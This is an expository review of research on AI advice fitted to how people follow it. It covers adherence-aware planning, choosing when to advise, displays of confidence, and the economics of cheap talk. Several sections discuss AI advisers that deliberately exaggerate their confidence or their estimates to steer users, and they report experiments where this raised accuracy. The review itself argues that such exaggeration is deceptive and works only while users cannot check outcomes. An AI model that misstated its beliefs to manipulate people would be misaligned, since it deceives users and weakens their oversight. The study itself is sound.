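The ambitious plan is worth more than 5 only when θ is greater than one half. At θ = 0.8 it is worth 7.4. At θ = 0.25 it is worth 4.4, so the patient would have been better off without the advice. The harm occurs when a patient follows the first recommendation but not the second.

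Grand-Clément and Pauphilet treat such problems as Markov decision processes, in which each action brings some immediate reward and affects the situation in which the person makes the next choice. Their adherence-aware version replaces the recommended policy with the policy people will actually follow:

effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

A computer can find the best recommendations by working backwards from the last step. After the operation, the best recommendation is to exercise, but the patient follows it only with probability θ, so having had the operation is worth 10θ rather than 10. At the first step, the adviser compares painkillers, which are worth 5, with recommending the operation, which is worth θ × 10θ + 5(1 − θ). This is the standard method for Markov decision processes, except that each step includes the chance that the person does the usual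 thing instead, so the advice is no harder to compute than ordinary advice.

Advice that ignores partial adherence can lead to results arbitrarily worse than usual practice, at any adherence level between 0% and 100%. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's small illustration, following the best policy perfectly would improve on usual practice by 10%. But the same recommendations do worse than usual practice unless adherence exceeds 95%, and 45% worse when adherence is about 48%. Adherence can be well below 95% in practice. They cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool's recommendations 71% of the time, and a World Health Organization report that patients' long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50%.

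Adherence-aware recommendations don't carry this risk if the model is right. The adviser can always recommend the usual policy, which people will carry out whether or not they listen, so the best recommendation is never worse than usual practice. Higher adherence also never makes the best result worse, provided the adviser adjusts the recommendations to it.

The best recommendation changes in jumps as adherence (θ) falls, and what people usually do affects where the jumps occur. In a simulated health problem, the best policy under full adherence gives a low drug dose to patients in the two mildest conditions and a high dose to those in the three most severe. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet tested this policy against three usual policies, each giving every patient the same dose.

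| Usual dose for everyone | Adherence above which the ordinary best policy is still best | Largest loss from ignoring adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 82% | 6.5% |
| Medium | 51% | 1.0% |
| High | 20% | close to 0% |

A designer may need to know more about what happens when people ignore the advice than about how often they ignore it. If what people usually choose is safe, a rough estimate of how often they follow the advice may be enough.

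If the designer knows only that θ lies in some range, the recommendation with the best worst case is the one for the lowest θ in that range. The designer therefore needs to know only the lower limit, but the resulting advice can be very cautious. If the knee patient's adherence could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, a designer following this rule would recommend painkillers and give up the chance of 7.4.

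Average adherence can also mislead an adviser when some patients follow advice more reliably than others. Suppose half of all patients follow every recommendation and half follow none. Average adherence is one half, so by the formula the operation is no better than painkillers. But if the adviser recommends the operation, the reliable patients get 10 and the others stay at 5, for an average of 7.5, because nobody has the operation and then skips the exercises. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's result for random adherence doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a person's decisions at different times are independent. Differences between people are a reason to recommend the more ambitious plan here, although they were earlier a reason to exaggerate an estimate less.

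### Learning how someone responds

*A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) estimates θ as the share of recommendations the person has followed so far and updates it after each decision. Its algorithm learns the best recommendations at the same time and doesn't need to know in advance how actions affect later situations. In simulations of managing a shop's stock and repairing machines, the algorithm did only slightly better than usual practice when θ was below one half, but when θ was above one half, it outperformed both usual practice and a standard learning algorithm.

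Counting how often a person follows advice works only when the recommendation differs from what they would have done anyway. If an adviser recommends painkillers to a patient who always takes them, the adviser can't tell from that choice whether the patient is willing to follow advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out this problem. It makes the cautious rule for an uncertain θ hard to abandon, because an adviser who keeps recommending the usual choice in case adherence is low will never find out that it is high.

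*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach and starts by assuming that people follow all advice. Its algorithm recommends whatever would be best at the highest adherence consistent with the evidence, then lowers its estimate of adherence as people decline its recommendations. For the knee patient, it would begin by recommending the operation. This guarantees that the algorithm learns, but the first patients may get poor advice if adherence turns out to be low. That is acceptable in a computer game, where Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm, but much less so in a hospital.

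Their algorithm estimates a separate adherence level for each situation and each recommended action, which takes a lot of data. They prove an upper bound on the number of playthroughs in which its advice falls more than ε short of the best. The bound grows with H²S²A/ε² for a task with H steps, S situations and A actions. For their game, with about 20 steps, 140 positions and 3 moves, H²S²A alone is about 24 million. This is a worst case, and real learning should be much faster, but no single user could supply that much data. A practical system would have to pool data across users or assume a simpler pattern of adherence.

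Chen and colleagues also let the adviser say nothing. A second algorithm applies a fixed penalty β for each piece of advice, so the adviser speaks only where advice could improve the total result by at least β. In the game, a bird collects stars and avoids walls. Simulated players received advice mainly where their own habits were poor. A player who chased stars received almost none in the part of the map with stars and no walls, and a player who avoided walls received little where there were mostly walls.

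A simpler way to reduce the need for data is to describe each user with a few numbers. In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Dieckow and Murena (2026) study an assistant that meets a user for the first time and can only make suggestions, which the user may reject. It has to learn how often the user accepts suggestions and what they do when they reject one. The paper's introductory example has the same arithmetic and threshold of one half as the knee operation, on a smaller scale.

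The assistant starts with a range of beliefs about the user and updates them after every action. If α is the probability of acceptance, the probability of seeing a particular action is:

α × (1 if it matches the suggestion, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (probability that the user would have chosen it anyway)

Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and the user alone would turn right half the time. The assistant suggests turning right. The user would do so with probability 0.9 if α is 0.8 and 0.6 if α is 0.2, so a right turn raises the chance that α is 0.8 only from 50% to 60%. The corresponding probabilities of a left turn are 0.1 and 0.4, so a left turn lowers that chance to 20%. Agreement is much weaker evidence than refusal because it could be a coincidence, but a simple count would give them equal weight.

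Before each suggestion, the assistant draws several possible users from its current beliefs, works out the best advice for each, and combines the results to choose what to suggest. Dieckow and Murena tested this on simulated users who walked across a grid toward a goal and liked or disliked landmarks on the way. The assistant did much better than one that always suggested the best move for the task when the grid had areas that strongly repelled the user and acceptance was 30% or less. It did as well as an assistant that knew the user's characteristics from the start. When acceptance declined over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for the most important moments.

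Performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its advice. A user who follows less of an ambitious plan than expected may get stuck halfway through it. For numerical estimates, the dangerous mistake is underestimating adherence, because a user who follows the advice more closely than expected will overshoot if the number was exaggerated. A designer therefore can't prevent both problems by always assuming low adherence or always assuming high adherence.

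These methods mostly assume that the adviser already knows what is good for the user. De Peuter and Kaski drop that assumption in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), where an assistant helps simulated users plan a day trip or manage stock and has to infer their goals and biases from what they do. An assistant that allowed for biases did better than one that didn't, and advising did better than learning the user's goals and then taking over the decisions. The inference is harder with real people, because someone who skips a famous museum may be making a planning mistake or may just dislike museums.

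Advice can also change how willing people are to follow the next piece. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick, Carpenter and Buman, 2026) models patients who receive daily treatment recommendations from an app. Each patient's capacity for engagement rises or falls with what the app recommends and whether the patient followed earlier recommendations. A demanding exercise today might bring more benefit if the patient does it, but make them less likely to do anything tomorrow. Choosing the best recommendation one day at a time worked well enough for some types of patient, but planning ahead made a large difference for others. In the worst outcomes for those patients, the gap between the result of the paper's algorithm and the best possible result was a third to a half as large as the gap for the next-best method.

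## Has fitting AI advice to its users improved their decisions?

The formulas for fitted advice depend on assumptions about how people respond, and most of the tests described so far used simulated people. Researchers have also tested fitted advice on real people by changing how confident an AI appears, what it recommends, or when it gives advice.

Fitted advice should at least lead to better decisions than the same adviser's ordinary advice. Ideally, the person and the AI together should also decide better than the AI alone, but advised people often don't. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles that measured the performance of people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16.

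### Changing the stated confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, made advice look more certain than it was. Participants answered 32 two-option questions by moving a pointer along a scale, with one answer at each end and complete uncertainty in the middle. The advice then appeared as a mark on the scale, and participants could move the pointer again. The four separate tasks were identifying the period of a painting, identifying the US city in a photograph, detecting sarcasm in online posts, and judging someone's income level from census data.

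The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, which made it fairly well calibrated. The researchers told participants that it was about 80% accurate but never told them whether a particular answer was right.

In the first set of data, from 246 people, participants changed their answers after advice about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore built a response model with two stages. The first predicts the probability that a person reacts to the advice at all, and the second predicts the new answer of someone who does. Both are small neural networks that use the person's first answer, the advice and details such as age and education. The expected loss from a piece of advice is then:

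P(react) × loss of the revised answer + (1 − P(react)) × loss of the first answer

The loss is a penalty that is small for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The researchers looked for the way of restating the AI's confidence that would make the expected loss as small as possible. If p is the AI's real confidence in its answer and q is the confidence on display, their rule is:

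ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

When α is 1 and β is 0, the display shows the AI's real confidence. Raising α exaggerates strong confidence more than weak confidence, while raising β increases the displayed confidence of even the least confident advice. For example, if both are 1, real confidence of 60% appears as 80%, 90% appears as 96%, and the display never falls below 73%. The recommended answer stays the same. The fitted rule had a large β, which Vodrahalli and colleagues take as a sign that advice is of little use to people until its confidence reaches a certain level.

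They then recruited 50 new participants for each task and randomly showed them either honest or altered confidence. Among Americans, altered confidence improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. The researchers also tested the rule they had fitted to Americans on UK participants in two of the tasks. The UK participants' final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with altered confidence for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from both countries (p = 0.009).

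This was a favourable test because the advice was usually much more accurate than the participants, so almost anything that made people follow it more would help. The advice was right about 90% of the time on paintings, compared with 64% for people alone, and 87% of the time on cities, compared with 71%. The American gains were smaller for sarcasm and income, where the advice was right 78% of the time and people alone 70% to 73%.

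A follow-up with 100 people on the paintings task also suggests that most of the improvement came from persuading people to follow the advice. One group saw near-certainty on every question, so the display couldn't show them which answers were doubtful. Adjusted for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points in this group, 28.5 points with the fitted rule and 19.0 points with honest confidence. Each group had only about 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the fitted rule, but its results give little reason to think that the fitting mattered. People who saw the fitted version finished at 82.7% accuracy, well below the 90% they would have reached by copying the advice.

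### Choosing when to speak

An adviser can also adapt to a user without altering its estimates, by withholding advice when the user is likely to do well alone. Noti and Chen (2022) tested this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, with 1,096 online participants making 54,800 predictions. Each participant read about roughly 50 criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each would break the terms of their release before trial, such as by missing a court date. An algorithm trained on 47,141 past cases made its own estimates.

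A second model controlled whether participants saw the algorithm's estimate. It was trained on 6,250 earlier human predictions to identify when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person. Participants first gave their own estimate. If the model then showed them the algorithm's estimate, they could use or ignore it; otherwise, their first estimate stood. Other groups received advice always, never or at random times. A final group received it exactly when the algorithm was more accurate than the person, which requires already knowing what each defendant did.

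| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average squared error | Average movement toward it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.281 | – |
| At random times | 0.245 | 0.77 |
| Always | 0.230 | 0.32 |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.219 | 0.81 |
| When it was in fact more accurate | 0.175 | 0.79 |

The trained model showed advice for 37% of predictions and was right about whether to show it 74% of the time. Participants' squared error was about 5% lower than with constant advice. They were about as accurate as the algorithm alone, slightly worse by squared error and slightly better by the average size of their mistakes. The last row shows that a better model of when to show advice could achieve much more.

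The last column uses a measure much like the weight of advice (WOA). People moved about a third of the way toward advice that always appeared, but more than three quarters of the way toward advice that appeared only sometimes. Within the random group, people who happened to receive less advice followed it more closely. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, though they can't say how much of the difference between groups it explains. Following advice more closely was not enough to improve decisions, since the random group still made worse predictions than the group that always saw advice.

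Constant advice also changed how people made their first estimates. The algorithm never gave a defendant a 0% risk, and participants who always saw its figures almost stopped choosing 0% themselves. People without advice chose 0% for 10.5% of their predictions, and those predictions were more accurate than their average. People given selective advice chose it at a similar rate, 11.0%. This is weak evidence that selective advice does less to replace what people already do well.

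Selective advice changed both the number and the kinds of mistakes people made. When the researchers classed every estimate above 30% as high risk, people with selective advice wrongly flagged 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke their terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. For every 1,000 defendants like those in the experiment, that is about 102 fewer false alarms and 31 more misses. A court that considers a miss more than three times as bad as a false alarm would prefer constant advice.

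### Changing what the AI recommends

Only one of these tests took place in a real workplace, the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which lengthened packing times. Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure. In some cases, workers have a better solution because they know something the algorithm doesn't. In others, they avoid following the instructions exactly because the prescribed packing is too complicated.

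Sun and colleagues built a new algorithm that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and adjusts its instructions for those packages. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. For the targeted packages, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time under the new algorithm and 29.5% under the old one, a relative reduction of 19.3%. They also report that the average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

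The reduction in packing time is more convincing than the reduction in switching to larger boxes, because an algorithm could eliminate switching by prescribing the largest box every time, which would waste cardboard and van space. The time saving is modest and applies only to the targeted packages, but it comes from workers doing their normal job.

McLaughlin and Spiess study recommendations for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a manager should hire an applicant. Their algorithm can recommend hiring, recommend against it or give no recommendation. They assume that a recommendation never causes a manager to switch to the opposite choice. If the algorithm gives a recommendation and the manager complies, that recommendation is the final decision. Otherwise, the manager's own choice stands.

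The algorithm should therefore focus on applicants the manager is likely to misjudge but willing to reconsider. Suppose a manager is right about 90% of local applicants and 55% of foreign ones, while the algorithm is right about 80% of each group. If the groups are the same size and the manager follows every recommendation, accuracy is 80% when the algorithm advises on everyone and 85% when it advises only on foreign applicants. A designer could find such cases in records of the mistakes managers make without help.

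In an online experiment, McLaughlin and Spiess asked participants to make 25 hiring decisions each and randomly varied the algorithm that advised them. Participants did better with recommendations designed to complement their own judgment than with recommendations designed to be the best decisions on their own. The most helpful algorithm assumed that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. People who used it outperformed both unassisted people and the best algorithm working alone, which few other combinations of people and algorithms in this area have done. However, the task was hypothetical, and the designers knew every applicant's true ability, which real employers never know.

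McLaughlin and Spiess also point out a difficulty for any response model, which is that people's reaction to a recommendation can depend on the whole pattern of recommendations they receive. If an algorithm recommends hiring everyone, a manager will probably stop paying attention, so data on how managers responded to a more selective algorithm would be a poor guide to the manager's response.

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri took a simpler approach in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their algorithm compares people's past decisions with the best strategy and picks one short tip to correct the most important difference, rather than advising on every move. In experiments where participants managed a virtual kitchen, these tips improved performance more than tips chosen by more obvious methods. Because people apply the tip themselves, it may also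 help them on later problems.

Liu and Sinchaisri tested a rough version of their counteraction formula in the last part of their forecasting game, the City Manager Game. In some rounds, they set the forecast from the organisation's AI as far from the true outcome as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side, so the average of the two was exactly right. For example, if the true figure was 500 and the personal AI forecast 460, the organisation's AI forecast 540.

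Participants' final forecasts were off by 24.9 on average in these rounds, compared with 30.3 when the organisation's AI gave its ordinary forecast. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 15.4 better to 4.5 worse, so the policy may not have helped at all. The test also favoured the policy, because the researchers calculated the counteracting forecast from the true outcome, which a real adviser wouldn't know.

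Much of the remaining error probably came from participants' first forecasts, which the policy did not take into account. In earlier rounds, participants had given their own forecast a weight of 0.35. First forecasts in the last part of the game were off by about 69 on average, and 35% of 69 is 24, almost exactly the error that remained. The full formula would also have corrected for each person's first forecast.

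### The case for showing the AI's real confidence

The strongest evidence against exaggerating confidence comes from a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026). Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of a further $20. They saw the correct answer after every statement. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its stated probabilities.

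Agarwal and colleagues' method depends on one curve, V(x), where x is the displayed probability that a statement is true and V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. The curve reflects everything the person does, such as searching the web, trusting the AI too little or making less effort when it looks confident. They assume that the response depends only on x, not on the wording or how the AI arrived at the figure. Under that assumption, a designer can measure the curve once and use it to predict the results of untested displays.

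In the first stage, 1,501 people each assessed 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability for each one. Their accuracy was a roughly convex function of that probability, dipping in the middle. People were right about 73% of the time when they saw 24%, 64% when they saw 57%, and 79% when they saw 81%.

Full disclosure is the best way to advise these people because their accuracy is a convex function of the probability the AI shows them, so merging messages can never improve it. Suppose the AI gives 42% of statements a probability of 24% and the other 58% a probability of 81%. If it shows each figure, people are right 73% of the time on the first group and 79% on the second, or about 76% overall. If it shows only the average, 57%, for every statement, they are right 64% of the time. Other researchers have found cases where less precise information worked better because it kept people from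 reducing their effort. Here, people did spend about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, but the loss of effort was too small to outweigh the benefit of the information.

The curve also shows when the AI should decide alone. When x is 81%, someone who accepts the AI's verdict is right 81% of the time, but people who saw that figure were right only 79% of the time. When x was 50%, the AI could only guess, while people were right 62% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the AI should decide whenever x was below 33% or above 69%, and leave the remaining statements to people. Perfectly rational people would never need this arrangement, because they could copy the AI whenever they had nothing better to go on.

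In the second stage, 2,000 new participants each assessed 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time.

| Policy | Accuracy expected from the first stage | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
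| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result, which is good evidence that the method works for this task. The largest error was for people without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for an AI also tend to be easy for people.

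Most of the gain came from dividing the work between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident also cut the time people spent, averaged over all statements, from 45 seconds to 20. Three levels of probability worked as well as exact probabilities, so a display of "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true" might be enough, although the experiment showed numbers, not words.

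Fitting the policy to particular kinds of user added little. Agarwal and colleagues divided participants by effort, earlier accuracy, overconfidence and understanding of the instructions, then calculated the best policy for each group. This raised predicted accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

The best display would be quite different if the designer wanted people to agree with the AI. The curve for agreement is not convex, and the best policy for it shows only two levels, one for everything up to 52% and another for everything above. That display would hide the difference between a near-certain verdict and a near-guess, which people need to know to decide accurately.

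### Why the fact-checkers underused the AI

Participants could have followed the AI too little because they underrated it or because they overrated their own evidence. Either error can produce the same curve, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people combined the AI's probability with their own evidence. They did this by comparing people who saw the probability with people who didn't, allowing for differences in effort.

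Overconfidence explained most of the problem. Correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 of the 2.2 points possible with perfect reasoning, while correcting people's view of the AI would have added only 0.1. Participants' own ratings also suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. The exact shares are less certain than the experiment's main results because the researchers had not planned the breakdown in advance and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

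The earlier experiment with radiologists found the opposite. Radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87 and the AI 0.26, where 1 is roughly the right weight for each source. The fact-checkers gave their own evidence 1.6 and the AI 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

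The right remedy depends on the cause. A record of how often the AI is right might help the radiologists. The fact-checkers already judged the AI's accuracy about correctly, so they would probably gain more from seeing how often they themselves are wrong when they feel certain. Telling people which facts an algorithm uses addresses a further problem by helping them see what their own knowledge adds, and it reduced errors in Balakrishnan and colleagues' forecasting experiment.

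### Do the two results on confidence conflict?

Vodrahalli and colleagues found that exaggerating the AI's confidence improved decisions. Agarwal and colleagues recommend showing the AI's real confidence, but their experiment doesn't contradict that finding because it never showed anyone an exaggerated probability. Its results can still be used to calculate what exaggeration would have achieved.

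Agarwal and colleagues consider a designer who assumes that people will always respond to a displayed probability as they did when it was the AI's real one. That designer would show 100% whenever the real probability was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. If people never noticed the change, their accuracy would be 74.7%, compared with 73.5% when shown the real probabilities. If they learned what the displayed figures meant, their accuracy would fall to 73.3%, because they could no longer tell a 75% case from a 99% one.

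The first figure is consistent with the 2022 result. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback, so their participants had little chance to discover that the confidence was inflated. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement and could have noticed much sooner. Nobody has yet tested both versions of the display with and without feedback on the same task, so we don't know how quickly people learn that the confidence is inflated.

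The gap in ability between adviser and user also differed. On paintings, the advice was 26 points more accurate than people alone, so pushing people toward it could help a great deal. GPT-4o was only about 4 points better than the fact-checkers. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while the fact-checkers saw it first and could then do research.

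The experiments agree that where the AI is confident and much better than the person, letting it decide works at least as well as exaggerating its confidence. Even if the fact-checkers had never seen through the exaggeration, they would have reached 74.7%, slightly less than the 75.1% predicted for the honest policy in which the AI decides the confident cases. Exaggeration is therefore most tempting where a person must make the final decision, for legal or other reasons.

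### What changes with a stronger AI

V(x) describes people, so Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with a newer model's probabilities without running another experiment. They chose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and gave it web access. By itself, it was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

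If people instead saw the newer model's probability for every decision, their predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, well above the 72.3% they achieved with GPT-4o but 3.4 points below the newer model alone. This estimate assumes that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities exactly as they responded to GPT-4o's in 2024. People who now expect more from AI might follow it more closely, which would narrow the gap with the model alone.

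Even this small role for people may be overstated. The researchers checked 20 of the statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that proportion holds for the other disagreements, the model was clearly wrong on only about 5% of statements, and in some cases where people appeared to correct it, the error was in the answer key.

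## Can an adviser exaggerate honestly, and would it keep working?

By the compensation formula, an adviser who believes the answer is 100 should tell the judge at 60 that it is 193. The judge then moves 30% of the way and ends at 100. The result is helpful, but the adviser has stated a figure they don't believe, and the plan depends on the judge not finding out. The argument against it has four premises:

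1. Either the judge knows how the adviser exaggerates, or the judge doesn't.
2. A judge who doesn't know will take 193 to be the adviser's real estimate. That is a false belief, and the adviser has caused it on purpose.
3. Causing a false belief on purpose, without the person's agreement, is deception.
4. A judge who does know can work back from 193 to 100. They then move 30% of the way toward 100 and end at 72, just as if the adviser had said 100.

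If all four premises hold, compensating exaggeration is either deceptive or useless.

### What the judge is left believing

A defender of exaggeration can reply that it makes the judge's final belief more accurate. The judge wanted to know the quantity, was wrong by 40, and is now exactly right. The judge is mistaken only about what the adviser thinks, which they never asked about.

But people later use what they believe about an adviser. If the judge tells a colleague that the assistant said 193, and the colleague adopts that figure, the colleague will be wrong by 93. If the judge asks a second assistant, which honestly reports 100, the judge will conclude that the two assistants disagree widely when they agree exactly.

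The formula also gives different answers to people who start from different estimates. If each person moves 30% of the way toward the advice, someone who starts at 60 hears 193, someone who starts at 90 hears 123, and someone who starts at 140 hears 7. If the three compare notes, they will have good reason to distrust the adviser.

Exaggerating also doesn't always make the judge's final belief more accurate. When the adviser reports honestly, only 30% of the adviser's error reaches the judge's answer, but if the adviser exaggerates enough to cancel the discount, all of it does. The judge may have had a good reason to hold back, like the shop manager who knew about the festival, and an adviser who exaggerates overrides that reason without hearing it.

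### Would a shared code make it honest?

False statements don't always deceive. Someone who says "I've told you a thousand times" misleads nobody about the number. If the judge and adviser both understand that "193" means 100 when said to someone whose own estimate is 60, the judge forms no false belief and the second premise doesn't apply. But the fourth premise then applies, because a judge who reads 193 as 100 will move only to 72.

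*Communication in context*, by Casella, Kartik and colleagues, shows a code of this kind developing in an experiment. A receiver could decline to play, in which case everyone got $2, or let a sender divide $10 between the two of them. The sender first promised an amount but didn't have to keep the promise. In a second version, two senders competed to be chosen. Competition raised the average promise from $4.80 to $5.60 in the first laboratory round. The amounts that senders gave and receivers expected barely changed, and receivers were no more willing to play.

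Casella and colleagues sum this up as "6 is the new 5". Both sides had adjusted to the inflated promises, so the inflation neither fooled receivers on average nor won them over. These senders had money to gain, unlike an adviser who only wants the judge to be right, but in both cases, once people share the code, they understand the bigger number to mean the smaller one.

An adviser could respond by exaggerating again. To make the judge decode the message as 193, the adviser would have to say 504. If the judge learned that rule too, the adviser would next have to say 1,541.

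In practice, a judge may know that an adviser exaggerates but not by how much. A figure of 193 could then be an honest 193 or an inflated 100. A careful judge would give the figure less weight, and an adviser who compensated for this would exaggerate more.

### What happens when listeners adjust

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and commit nobody to anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the message but wants a somewhat different action from the sender. It shows that the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. Under further assumptions, communication becomes more informative as their preferences get closer.

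Suppose a figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the adviser always wants the listener to settle 10 above the truth. The listener can't trust a precise claim, because the adviser would inflate it. But the adviser can credibly report whether the figure is above or below 30. A listener who hears "below" chooses 15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above" chooses 65. If the figure is exactly 30, the adviser wants the listener at 40, halfway between 15 and 65. The adviser therefore prefers 15 for any lower figure and 65 for any higher one, and has no reason to lie. If the adviser wanted the listener only 1 above the truth, they could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges.

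Even an adviser who wants only an accurate decision has some of the same incentives as a salesman when the judge is stubborn. The adviser believes 100 and wants the judge to end at 100, but the judge would choose 72 even knowing what the adviser believes. This disagreement about how much weight the advice deserves has the same effect as a bias of 28.

In Sobel and Crawford's model every listener sees through the sender. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add credulous listeners, who take messages literally. One of their examples concerns a sender who cares about the average response of a large audience. If b is how far above the truth the sender wants that average to be, and c is the share of credulous listeners, the sender's message is:

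message = truth + b / c

Suppose a financial analyst knows that a share is worth 100 and wants investors to value it at 110 on average. If half of the investors are credulous, the analyst says 120. Sophisticated investors subtract 20 and arrive at the true value, while credulous ones believe 120. If only one investor in ten is credulous, the analyst says 200. Fewer investors are deceived, but each is wrong by 100 instead of 20, so the average squared error across all investors rises from 200 to 1,000.

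Kartik and colleagues also consider a single listener who may or may not be credulous. Their reasoning can be applied to the judge at 60. Suppose a credulous judge moves 30% of the way toward the stated figure, and a decoding judge moves 30% of the way toward the estimate behind it. The adviser doesn't know which kind of judge is listening, wants the smallest expected squared error, and says 60 + k × (estimate − 60). If c is now the probability that the judge is credulous, the adviser has no reason to change k when:

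c × (0.3k − 1) = (1 − c) × 0.7 / k

The left side is the harm from pushing a credulous judge further past the truth. The right side is the gain the adviser would expect from raising a decoding judge's estimate with a slightly higher message than usual. The decoding judge knows about this temptation and allows for it, so the adviser never gets the gain. The exaggeration still grows until the two sides balance.

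| Chance that the judge is credulous | Advice | Decoding judge ends at | Credulous judge ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 193 | – | 100 |
| 90% | 196 | 72 | 101 |
| 50% | 217 | 72 | 107 |
| 10% | 322 | 72 | 139 |

The decoding judge ends at 72 in every case, so exaggeration achieves nothing with them. The rarer credulous judges are, the more they overshoot. In the bottom row they end up wrong by almost 39, hardly better than the 40 they started with. An adviser who could commit to saying 193 would avoid the overshoot, but would have to resist trying to move the decoding judge.

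A dislike of lying limits the exaggeration without eliminating it. In another of Kartik and colleagues' examples, every listener is sophisticated, and the sender's dislike of a lie equals a constant times the square of the lie's size. If the sender wants the listener's estimate to be 10 above the truth, the inflation for high true values approaches 10 when the constant is 1, but only 1 when the constant is 10. Listeners decode the message in both cases, so the sender tells a lie they dislike and gains nothing from it.

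These results assume that messages can always go higher, but stated confidence can't exceed 100%. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik finds that when lying carries a penalty, senders with different information send the same messages at the top of the scale. Even a listener who knows this can't tell those senders apart.

### How confident advisers keep or lose credibility

The theory assumes that sophisticated listeners already know how an adviser talks, but real people have to learn it, usually by seeing how the advice turned out. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when people can see this. In the first study, 184 participants estimated people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, with advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others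 about 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the correct weight after each one.

Participants later rated their advisers' credibility on a five-point scale. Confidence raised the average rating of advisers who had been right (4.00, against 3.67 for hesitant ones) but lowered it for those who had been wrong (2.23, against 2.84 for hesitant ones).

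Confidence had less effect on what participants did. For the next five photographs, they received advice without stated confidence. They moved their estimates 84% of the way toward the advice of an adviser who had been right, and 54% toward that of one who had been wrong five times in a row. The adviser's earlier confidence made no significant difference. An overconfident adviser can evidently lose people's respect but still keep considerable influence.

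A second study, with 377 participants, varied whether people could check the adviser's accuracy. With free feedback, accuracy again determined influence. Without feedback, participants moved 93% of the way toward confident advisers and 60% toward hesitant ones, whether or not the advice was right. A third group could use one ticket in the prize lottery to buy feedback before each of five photographs. They bought it 1.58 times on average when the adviser was hesitant and 0.63 times when the adviser was confident.

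Exaggerated confidence can therefore keep working for a long time where outcomes are hidden or hard to check, partly because it discourages people from checking. It doesn't give an adviser lasting influence where people can see the outcomes. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' calculation that exaggerated probabilities would help their fact-checkers only until the fact-checkers learned what the figures meant.

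Sah and colleagues tested advisers who were right every time or wrong every time. They did not test the case that matters most for compensation, an adviser who is usually right and deliberately overstates. Such an adviser may fare badly with numerical estimates. When the true value is revealed to be 100, an adviser who said 193 looks incompetent, even though they knew the answer.

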